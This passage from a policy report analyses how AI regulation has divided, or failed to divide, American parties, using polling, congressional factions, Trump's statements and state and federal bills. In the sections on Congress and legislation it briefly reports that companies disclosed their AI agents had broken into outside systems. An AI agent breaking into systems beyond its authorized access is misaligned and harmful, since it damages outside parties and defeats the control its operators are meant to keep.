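| Ozone depletion | Scientists | Treaty limiting CFCs | No limits on American companies alone | Low | No |
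| GM food | Consumer groups, organic food companies | Labels | No labels, then one national rule | No harm confirmed | No |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Health officials | School requirement, usually set by health boards | Wide use | Low | Not until the 2020s |
| HPV vaccine | Health officials, Merck | School requirement passed by legislatures | Quick mandates | Low | Partly; Republicans also fought each other |
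| COVID-19 vaccines | Trump administration, health officials | Vaccination, later mandates | Wide use | Very high | On mandates |
| Nuclear power | Environmental groups, some scientists | Fewer plants, stricter rules | More plants, faster licensing | High after accidents | Yes from about 1980, much less now |
| Children's online safety | Parents, former employees | Legal duties for platforms | Weaker duties | High for affected families | No |
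| Nanotechnology | Scientists, environmental groups | Research, some regulation | Room to develop products | No harm widely known | No |

Visible harm did not prevent division. The parties split over the COVID-19 vaccine although the disease killed more than a million Americans. They agreed on protecting the ozone layer when almost nobody had noticed any harm from its depletion. Industry opposition doesn't explain the division either. Food and social media companies fought new rules without splitting the parties, while Merck helped cause a split by campaigning for a mandate for its HPV vaccine. Industry seems to have had more influence on how strong the rules were than on whether the parties divided.

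Conflict between party leaders fits the cases best as an explanation, but this is partly true by definition, because people call an issue partisan partly when leaders take opposite sides on it. The explanation also fits COVID-19 less well, because the partisan vaccine gap appeared even though Trump and Biden both recommended the shots.

The remedy may matter more than the table suggests. Both vaccines that divided people went into their own or their children's bodies, while the ozone treaty and food labels placed requirements on companies, as mandatory testing of frontier AI models would. But the hepatitis B vaccine also went into people's bodies and didn't cause a fight, while nuclear power caused one without requiring people to put anything in their bodies. CFC producers also had substitutes to sell, whereas an AI company whose model fails a test may have nothing ready to replace it.

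Eight cases are too few to show which of these five factors is decisive. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and eight cases could cover at most a quarter of them. The cases also influenced one another, as when the fight over COVID-19 spread to older vaccines, and they come from periods when hostility between the parties differed. They were chosen because their outcomes are well known, which makes it easy to find a factor that seems to explain them. A better test would be to list the technical risks that Congress considered in some decade, pick a sample without looking at the outcomes, and then check which factors went with party conflict.

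Such a sample would probably contain few issues that divide the parties, since Kahan is surely right that most risks never become partisan. But most risks also never draw a president's attention or campaign money. AI has drawn both, so it is probably much more likely to divide the parties than a typical technical risk is.

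## How far has AI divided the parties, and along which identities?

AI divides Democrats and Republicans in Congress more than it divides their voters, and the division among voters is recent. As late as 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Republicans have since grown calmer and Democrats more alarmed. Most people in both parties still want the government to do more. Some of the industry's loudest critics are Republicans, but their reasons have little in common with those of Democratic critics.

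### How voters traded places

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who felt more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell 9 points after 2023, to 50 percent.

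In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2025 the gap had closed, with nearly two-thirds of the change coming from Republicans becoming less concerned. The national total changed little because Democrats became more concerned over the same period. If the parties had been the same size, the total would have fallen only from 52.5 to 50.5 percent.

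Republicans probably shifted partly because Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made American leadership in AI one of his goals. Several technology executives whom Republicans had distrusted also became friendlier to him. But Pew's surveys are too far apart to show exactly when Republicans changed their minds, and some may have done so before the election.

Trust in regulators also seems to depend on who is in charge. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats usually want more regulation, so their low trust in their own government probably had a lot to do with Trump running it.

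By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans were. In YouGov's poll, they were 24 points more likely to call its risks very serious. This gap isn't directly comparable with those in Pew's series, because people can feel more concerned than excited about AI without thinking its risks very serious. YouGov interviewed people about a week after Trump dismissed warnings about AI as exaggerated. Some Republicans may have been following his lead, though one poll isn't enough to establish that.

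Some of the Democrats' worry may come from being out of power and could shrink under a Democratic president. In July 2026, Daniller and colleagues found a smaller party gap on AI's role in the economy than on unemployment or the cost of healthcare, housing and food.

Views of AI companies have also become more divided by party. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of 100 highly visible companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, saw "cultural fault lines" forming over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy," a mocking word for rule by male technology billionaires.

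Company reputations are only a rough guide to what people think of AI. X belongs to Elon Musk, who led Trump's cost-cutting program in 2025, and many people who rate X are probably thinking of him. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) therefore exaggerated when it wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100, with a gap of only 1 point between the parties.

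*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in an April poll for Fox News, 53 percent of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavorable one. Independents were the most negative, at 64 percent unfavorable, so disliking AI is not specific to Democrats. Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were only slightly more favorable than Republicans overall, at 57 percent. Voters in households earning at least $100,000 a year were about as favorable as Republicans, at 54 percent, so income may explain some of the apparent party difference.

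### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

Politicians could widen the party gap by linking AI to people's existing beliefs about the economy. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues studied those beliefs in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, using a November 2023 YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. Respondents said, for example, whether they thought AI would replace or complement workers, whether it would raise or lower wages, and how it would affect prices and hiring.

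The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their whole pattern of answers. Someone who expected AI to replace workers, lower wages and reduce hiring would probably be grouped with others who gave the same answers, whatever their age or party. Researchers choose the number of groups partly by how well it fits the data, so the groups summarize opinion rather than identify fixed types of people.

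*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) identifies four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to enhance what workers can do, and "Substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. Substituters were significantly more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

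An early version of the article, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, concluded that these beliefs were already dividing voters along existing party lines and that politicians could easily exploit them. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, interpreted the results to mean that AI would become part of current political debates. This is less certain because Substituters favor both taxes on automation, which mostly appeal to the left, and restrictions on immigration, which mostly appeal to the right. A candidate of either party could therefore offer these voters part of what they want.

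Party lines may also have shifted since the survey. In an experiment from that survey, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues found in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* that Democrats were especially likely to prefer AI to offshoring, in which companies move jobs abroad. In 2023, Pew was still finding more concern about AI among Republicans. The Russell Sage Foundation notes that no dataset follows these beliefs over time, and it is paying for Magistro to survey 2,000 people in each of four rounds over 18 months. Until those results arrive, we can't know whether Substituters have been moving toward the Democrats.

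Northeastern Global News reports that Americans and Canadians across party lines preferred retraining by a wide margin to any other response to job losses from AI. Retraining is easy to agree on because it places no limits on the companies that develop AI.

### The wider gap in Congress

In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats endorsed 85 joint recommendations on AI. But in June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the parties were divided. Mathur used public statements and bills to classify 256 of the 535 members of Congress, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans, as generally positive, generally critical or mixed on AI. Nearly 70 percent of these Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the opposite view.

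Mathur called the method subjective, and it probably makes the parties look further apart on AI than they are. Members who had sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards usually counted as critical, as did some who wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI. A member who is excited about AI and wants companies to test it first could therefore be put in the same category as one who wants to stop it. Members who wanted easier permits for AI infrastructure usually counted as positive, although many Republicans favor easier permits for almost any construction.

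The database omits more than half of Congress. Members with no clear record on AI may be less committed to a side, so omitting them may exaggerate the division. The classification also came before companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. Those disclosures gave Republicans in particular a new reason to reconsider.

When Mathur emailed every member to check the classification, Democrats' communications staff called and wrote to say that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat who had warned of "a revolution on our hands," sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations. Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical category. Without those changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been about 9 points higher, nearly as large as the positive share of Republicans. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed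 to very positive.

Republicans in Congress therefore seem to risk little by openly supporting AI, while many Democrats are nervous about appearing to oppose it. That could change quickly if Democrats decided that voters would reward them for opposing AI.

Republican officials don't always resist regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which cut the gap from 32 points to 16. Statistical analysis didn't confirm that Republicans had moved more than Democrats, so part of the narrowing may be chance. Party was strongly related to whether officials wanted regulation, but not clearly related to how they expected AI to affect local jobs,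 incomes or inequality. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among state legislators, who differed more over the government's role than over the dangers.

### Neither party owns the issue

In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In March, NBC News (2026) had similarly found that voters didn't think either party was handling AI well. Voters did choose between the parties in an April Fox News poll, where 51 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans. Only 3 percent gave any other answer, which suggests that the question pushed people to pick a side, and the 5-point difference was within the margin of error.

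Some people may agree with neither party on AI because they don't know what either one wants, and others because they dislike both positions. Pew's question doesn't separate the two groups, but the first is probably large because the parties have sent mixed messages. Those people are easier to win over, since a party only has to make its position known. To win over the others, a party may have to change its position and perhaps give up donations from the AI industry.

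Parties usually take a long time to build an advantage on an issue, such as the Democrats' 14-point lead on healthcare in Pew's July survey. Neither party has such an advantage on AI. Democrats could present AI regulation as corporate oversight, which fits the party's existing image. Republicans could present testing as national security and limits on chatbots as protection for families. Either party could succeed, but the first to claim the issue prominently may push the other toward the opposite position.

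Democrats may have a slight advantage on AI, though few people vote on the issue. In the Fox News poll, 13 percent of Republicans thought Democrats would handle AI better, and independents preferred Democrats by 54 to 46 percent.

### The factions and their reasons

The largest Republican faction in Congress supports the industry. Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that AI could greatly improve people's lives and that the less government was involved, the better. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue." For members who share Barr's view, the harms of even a popular safety rule could outweigh its benefits, because AI has military uses.

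But fear of China can also lead Republicans to favor regulation. Some of those most worried about China want to restrict exports of advanced chips, a policy Nvidia has fought. The same worry could justify government tests of whether a new model helps foreign hackers. A Republican who takes the China argument seriously might therefore oppose a general licensing system but support national security tests.

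Populist conservatives start from distrust of the people who build AI. Josh Hawley has warned about lost jobs and about chatbots that harm children. Steve Bannon signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. He also praised a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). The actress Whoopi Goldberg and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised the book too.

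The writer Jasmine Sun uses the term "AI populism" for the view that AI is "an elite political project to be resisted." People who hold this view may not care whether a chatbot is useful, because they object to billionaires forcing the technology on everyone else. precariatmusings, in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, quotes the definition but doubts that most people have worked out such a worldview. If that doubt is correct, anger at AI could easily shift to another target, such as banks or immigration.

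Religious and family conservatives overlap with the populists but worry more about human dignity and children. Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone of the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage, criticized their own side's leaders in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that Republican leaders had twice failed to "jam" preemption of state AI laws into bills that Congress had to pass. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposed preemption. In December 2025 he proposed limits on data centers and new protections for children who use AI.

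Pope Leo XIV has given Catholics a further reason to pay attention to AI. In May 2025 he told cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. His influence on American voters is hard to see so far. In the April Fox News poll, 52 percent of Catholics had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43 percent of all voters. But only a few hundred of the roughly 1,000 people polled would have been Catholic, and those who like AI may still agree with the pope that it needs moral limits.

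Democratic critics also have several complaints. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told NOTUS that AI "can be read as an attack on organized labor," and pointed to data centers' environmental effects and the industry's closeness to Trump. Democrats who focus on monopoly worry about the power and wealth of a few companies. These groups can agree that the industry has too much power but disagree about bills. Construction unions often support data centers because their members build them, while environmentalists may want to stop the same projects. Critics of monopoly may fear that a strict licensing system would protect the largest AI companies from new competitors.

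Pro-innovation Democrats want rules that leave room for the industry to grow. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the next year. Some Democrats share Republicans' worry about China. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's campaign spending "obviously affects members of Congress." Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular Democrat is cautious about regulation because of donations, local jobs or conviction.

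These factions make two cross-party alliances possible. Populist Republicans can work with left-wing Democrats to restrict AI, and pro-industry Republicans can work with moderate Democrats on a light national standard. If Mathur's classification is roughly right, the first alliance has few Republicans to draw on, at most 17 in the House and Senate combined (fewer than 15 percent of 118).

Researchers don't yet know how much these identities shape what ordinary voters think about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a registered experiment to find out. Some participants reflect on their economic identity and others on their cultural identity. They then answer questions about AI policy and divide $100 among four organizations. Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people, enough to detect only fairly large differences in how the two kinds of reflection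 affect different groups.

### "Woke AI," "doomers" and Anthropic

The phrase "AI safety" has meant several things, and some of them divide the parties much more than others. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces the term to researchers who feared that an advanced AI would turn against humanity. Other specialists then raised concerns about biased software in policing, lending and hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies also trained their products to avoid falsehoods and hate speech, and people began to call all of this safety.

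In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of nonwhite American founding fathers, apparently because the company had tried to make its images more diverse. Conservatives took this as proof that technology companies were building "woke AI," meaning AI with left-wing values. Musk led an effort to redefine safety as removing such restrictions, arguing that an AI that lies to be politically correct is itself dangerous.

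A Republican who associates AI safety with policing speech may distrust a bill on catastrophic risk because it is called an AI safety bill. But the dispute hasn't turned Republicans against all regulation. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality, which also lets the government influence how companies build AI.

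"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." People who use the word treat a disagreement about evidence as a matter of temperament, so they can avoid discussing whether a particular danger is real. The word doesn't match party lines well, since it fits Bannon better than it fits most Democrats.

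Anthropic has become the main target of both labels. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would benefit it, and critics pointed to former Biden officials on its staff. The conflict grew in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Washington Times reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company," although many conservatives also dislike government surveillance of citizens.

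The 1-point gap in Anthropic's reputation could mean that these attacks had little effect on voters. But the other AI companies in the poll had become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, so the attacks may have kept Anthropic from gaining Republican support in the same way. The poll can't show which explanation is right, because 2026 was the first year it included Anthropic.

### Trump's changing signals

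In September 2026, Trump told Republicans fairly clearly that they shouldn't worry about AI. He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that after Anthropic head Dario Amodei again called for a slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails, Trump called the safety concerns a hoax and said the only guardrail needed was a "high IQ" president.

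Trump also renamed AI "super intelligence" in a speech at the UN on September 22, in which he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later, he signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House (2026), in *Fact Sheet*). In October, he called anyone who still used the old term the enemy, although his order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*).

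A name can become a sign of party loyalty much faster than a policy can, because using it takes no knowledge. If Republicans start to say "super intelligence" and Democrats keep saying "AI," pollsters will have to choose a term that one side associates with its opponents. The conservative website RedState also linked the new name to national identity. Its headline on the UN speech, in Clark's *Trump* (2026), said that "globalists" would never control super intelligence, which makes international safety rules look like a threat to national independence.

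The new name also makes Trump's later statements harder to interpret. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, which Bernie Sanders wants to ban. Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" on November 6 (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*), but he may only have meant that he supports AI.

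Two weeks later he sounded more cautious. On November 20, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" and that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

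This could matter to Republicans in Congress. A senator who wants guardrails can now quote the president, and joint rules with China would weaken the argument that American restraint only helps Beijing. But there are good reasons to doubt that Trump has changed his mind. The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist rules that stifled development (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). At the same talks, Xi was the one who called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found few concrete results from the trip.

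Trump had also combined dismissal with diplomacy in September, when he called the concerns a hoax and agreed with Xi to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He may see a deal with China as something a strong president negotiates, and domestic regulation as something his opponents want. Republican voters who heard all of these statements could find support in them for almost any view. If he endorsed a particular bill, they would have a clearer cue, but even that might come too late to persuade some of them, as when his supporters booed his advice to get vaccinated.

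### Where the division is real

The parties differ by different amounts on different parts of the issue. The table gives the most recent comparisons for voters.

| Subject | Measure, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Division among voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Risks of AI are very serious, September (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | Real |
| Pace of development | AI is developing too fast, September (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | Real, but most in both parties agree |
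| Regulation in general | Government has done too little, summer (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | Real, but most in both parties agree |
| Testing before release | Support for a formal government review, June (AI Policy Institute) | 76% | 64% | Slight |
| Data centers | Opposition to local AI data centers (NOTUS) | Most | Most | Slight |
| Catastrophic risk | No comparable question | Unknown | Unknown | Unmeasured |

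Data centers are the best example of an issue that divides politicians more than voters. Republican members of Congress often talk about building the power plants and pipelines that AI needs, and Alan Armstrong, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, complained that some Democrats were blaming AI for higher utility bills. Yet most voters in both parties oppose having an AI data center nearby. A Republican who lives next to a proposed site can worry about noise, water and electricity prices regardless of what the party says about beating China.

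Catastrophic risk may be the opposite case. Few people have any experience of it, so they have to rely on someone they trust, and Trump's "hoax" remark was aimed at this danger. Republicans who took their view from him would move more on this subject than on data centers. The 24-point gap in YouGov's poll can't show whether that has happened, because people who call AI's risks "very serious" may be thinking of jobs, privacy or children. A better poll would ask Republicans and Democrats every few months how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills many people.

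### Parties in other countries

AI doesn't seem to divide parties as clearly outside the United States. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main center-left and center-right groups. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023. Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology had almost no effect on opinion in seven countries, although Cremaschi and colleagues found that party support mattered in Germany. In Canada, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. Such differences can distort policy even where the parties agree. Most of these countries have no AI companies as large as the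 American ones and no leader who has made the technology a test of loyalty, so their parties have had less reason to divide.

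## When has cross-party concern about AI produced action, and when has it not?

Lawmakers have passed AI rules mainly when large technology companies accepted them or had little to lose. Rules that would have cost AI companies more have stalled or passed only in weaker form, even with support from both parties. The industry suffered its worst defeat in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws. That vote left existing state laws in force but added no new ones.

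The table compares ten measures. Pollsters rarely ask about particular bills, so the column on public attention is a rough judgment.

| Measure | Public attention | How the parties lined up | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal, 2025) | Moderate | Nearly unanimous | Digital rights groups | Law |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (federal, 2025) | Low among voters, high among officials | Democrats and a few Republicans against, until nearly everyone was | State officials, child safety groups, populist conservatives | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
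| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Low outside the industry | Democrats on both sides | AI companies, investors | Veto |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Low | A Democratic bill in a Democratic state | Some technology trade groups | Law, weaker than SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Low | Support from both parties | AI investors, trade groups | Law, after the governor weakened it |
| HB 286 (Utah, 2026) | Low | Republicans on both sides | White House | Died |
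| "AI bill of rights" (Florida, 2026) | Low | Republicans on both sides | State House leaders | Passed one chamber only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (federal, 2025–26) | Low until September 2026 | One lead sponsor from each party | Trump opposes new rules | No floor vote |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (federal, 2026) | Higher, after the July break-ins | Senior members of both parties negotiating | Maria Cantwell wanted stronger terms | Talks stalled |
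| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal, 2026) | Higher, after the July break-ins | Lead sponsors are an independent and a Democrat | Trump, Republican leaders | No floor vote |

### Deepfakes

In 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to take them down after a victim asks. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta, Google and other large platforms endorsed it. It passed the House 409–2.

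Digital rights groups objected that people could use the deadline to suppress lawful speech, because platforms would have little time to check each request. But these groups had few allies in Congress and no large industry behind them. Frances Lee's research suggests that a president's support for a bill tends to drive the other party away, yet no House Democrat voted against this one, which Trump supported. Few politicians would want to defend a vote against a bill meant to protect abused teenagers.

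Even this bill needed two attempts. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, and leaders added it to a year-end spending package that collapsed over unrelated disputes. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it.

Cruz and Klobuchar later negotiated over a bill on catastrophic AI risk but could not agree. They had already worked together on the deepfake law, so the obstacle was probably what the new bill would do. The deepfake law mostly punishes individuals whom nobody defends, while a catastrophic risk law would give the government power over some of the country's most valuable companies and force Congress to decide what happens to state laws.

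### How the ban on state laws collapsed

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. Because it was in a budget bill, the ban needed only a simple majority in the Senate. It was the top priority of technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's technology advisers backed it too.

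Provisions in a budget bill have to affect federal money, so Cruz attached the ban to broadband grants. The version his committee published on June 5 involved $500 million in new grants (Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later version still put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk. The link satisfied the budget rules but created new opponents. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the threat to grants, and that others thought their states already had valuable AI laws.

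In a poll that April, Eichen and colleagues had found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI. These voters had powerful, already organized allies in state officials, who were the ban's most effective opponents. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among those opposed. They stood to lose some of their power, which gave them the kind of concentrated interest that Mancur Olson thought makes a group organize.

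The Senate count still looked close at the end of June. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, and Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that four Republicans had openly opposed the ban from the start. Together they had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Then one of the four, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. That left the open opponents with 50 votes, too few because an amendment fails on a tie. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, but the compromise gave the ban a chance.

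The compromise on banning state AI laws lasted less than 24 hours. *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* describes a day of anger from the populist right, led by Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis. Critics on the left thought the ban's exceptions were too weak. The text would have barred state laws that imposed burdens on AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the meaning of "burdens" could cause endless lawsuits. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that states had passed protections that Congress had not, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban.

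By then the ban was going to lose, and Republicans had little reason to go on record in favor of it. Cruz admitted that many senators wanted to avoid the vote, according to a report in The Hill quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. He then voted to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

The 99–1 margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed preemption, because one or two votes had decided the outcome and most Republicans then joined the winning side. Republican leaders tried again later that year to pass preemption through the annual defense bill, and failed. The obstacles to passing legislation usually protect the industry from regulation, but here they worked against it because the companies needed Congress to act.

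Republican senators also had some reason to fear their own voters. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 people for *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. It found that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who favored preemption. Voters weigh many other things in a real election, so the survey probably overstates the risk to senators.

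### California and New York

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers whose violations caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did prominent investors and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it.

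California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Party conflict can't explain the veto, since Newsom and the legislature's leaders were all Democrats.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who warn of dangers. It has no shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a provision for outside audits before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and most leading developers had already published similar safety plans voluntarily.

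New York's RAISE Act was weakened after it passed. The legislature approved it in June 2025, with a 58–1 vote in the state Senate. That version prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had until the end of the year to decide, and she negotiated changes in the meantime. The version she accepted in December dropped the prohibition, took much of its language from SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. It kept one rule stricter than SB 53's, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and set up a state office to oversee developers.

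The two governors may have sincerely doubted the stronger bills, or they may have worried about losing companies and donors. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, but both cases fit Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Few voters were following the details, so a governor who replaced a ban with a requirement to publish plans risked little public anger and could still claim to have signed a safety law.

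### Utah and Florida

In two Republican states, Trump tried to stop AI rules that members of his own party wanted. In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286. Like SB 53, it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required them to plan for children's safety. A House committee approved the bill unanimously. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's legislative leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The legislature did not pass the bill before the session ended.

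In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" that included parental controls on the chatbots children use. The state Senate passed a version by a wide margin, but the House never voted on it. Its Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to leave AI policy to the federal government. Perez and DeSantis had also been fighting over other matters for a year, so Trump's position may not have decided the outcome.

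Trump had no such influence over Hochul, who announced her agreement on the RAISE Act about a week after he signed an order against state AI laws. This difference in influence could divide the parties even if legislators in both want similar rules. If Republican states drop their safety bills to avoid a conflict with the president while Democratic states pass theirs, voters will mostly see AI safety laws passed by Democrats.

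The Utah case also casts some doubt on the idea that rules pass once they cost companies little. HB 286 would have required little more than California already did. The White House may have objected more to the precedent than to the cost, since a safety law in a conservative state would have made it harder to present state regulation as a Democratic project.

### What presidents did without Congress

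Presidents have acted on AI faster than Congress has, both to regulate it and to prevent regulation. In 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

In December 2025, after two attempts to preempt state AI laws had failed in Congress, Trump signed an executive order against those laws. He told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and directed his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them.

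On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a federal review of security risks. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order expressly did not require licenses.

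The administration kept the details of its voluntary framework secret. Democrats were still demanding answers in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

This was stronger government action against a frontier developer than anything Congress had seriously considered. It shows that Trump was willing to use power, but not that there was the political will to pass a rule against opposition. Trump didn't ask any legislator to take a difficult vote. Companies couldn't predict what would lead the government to act, and the next president could abandon the approach. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration over the military's use of its models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much concern about safety motivated the action.

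Trump has shown more political will in trying to stop states from regulating AI. His administration backed preemption in two major bills, risked a fight with Republican governors and opposed a popular cause with no obvious reward from voters.

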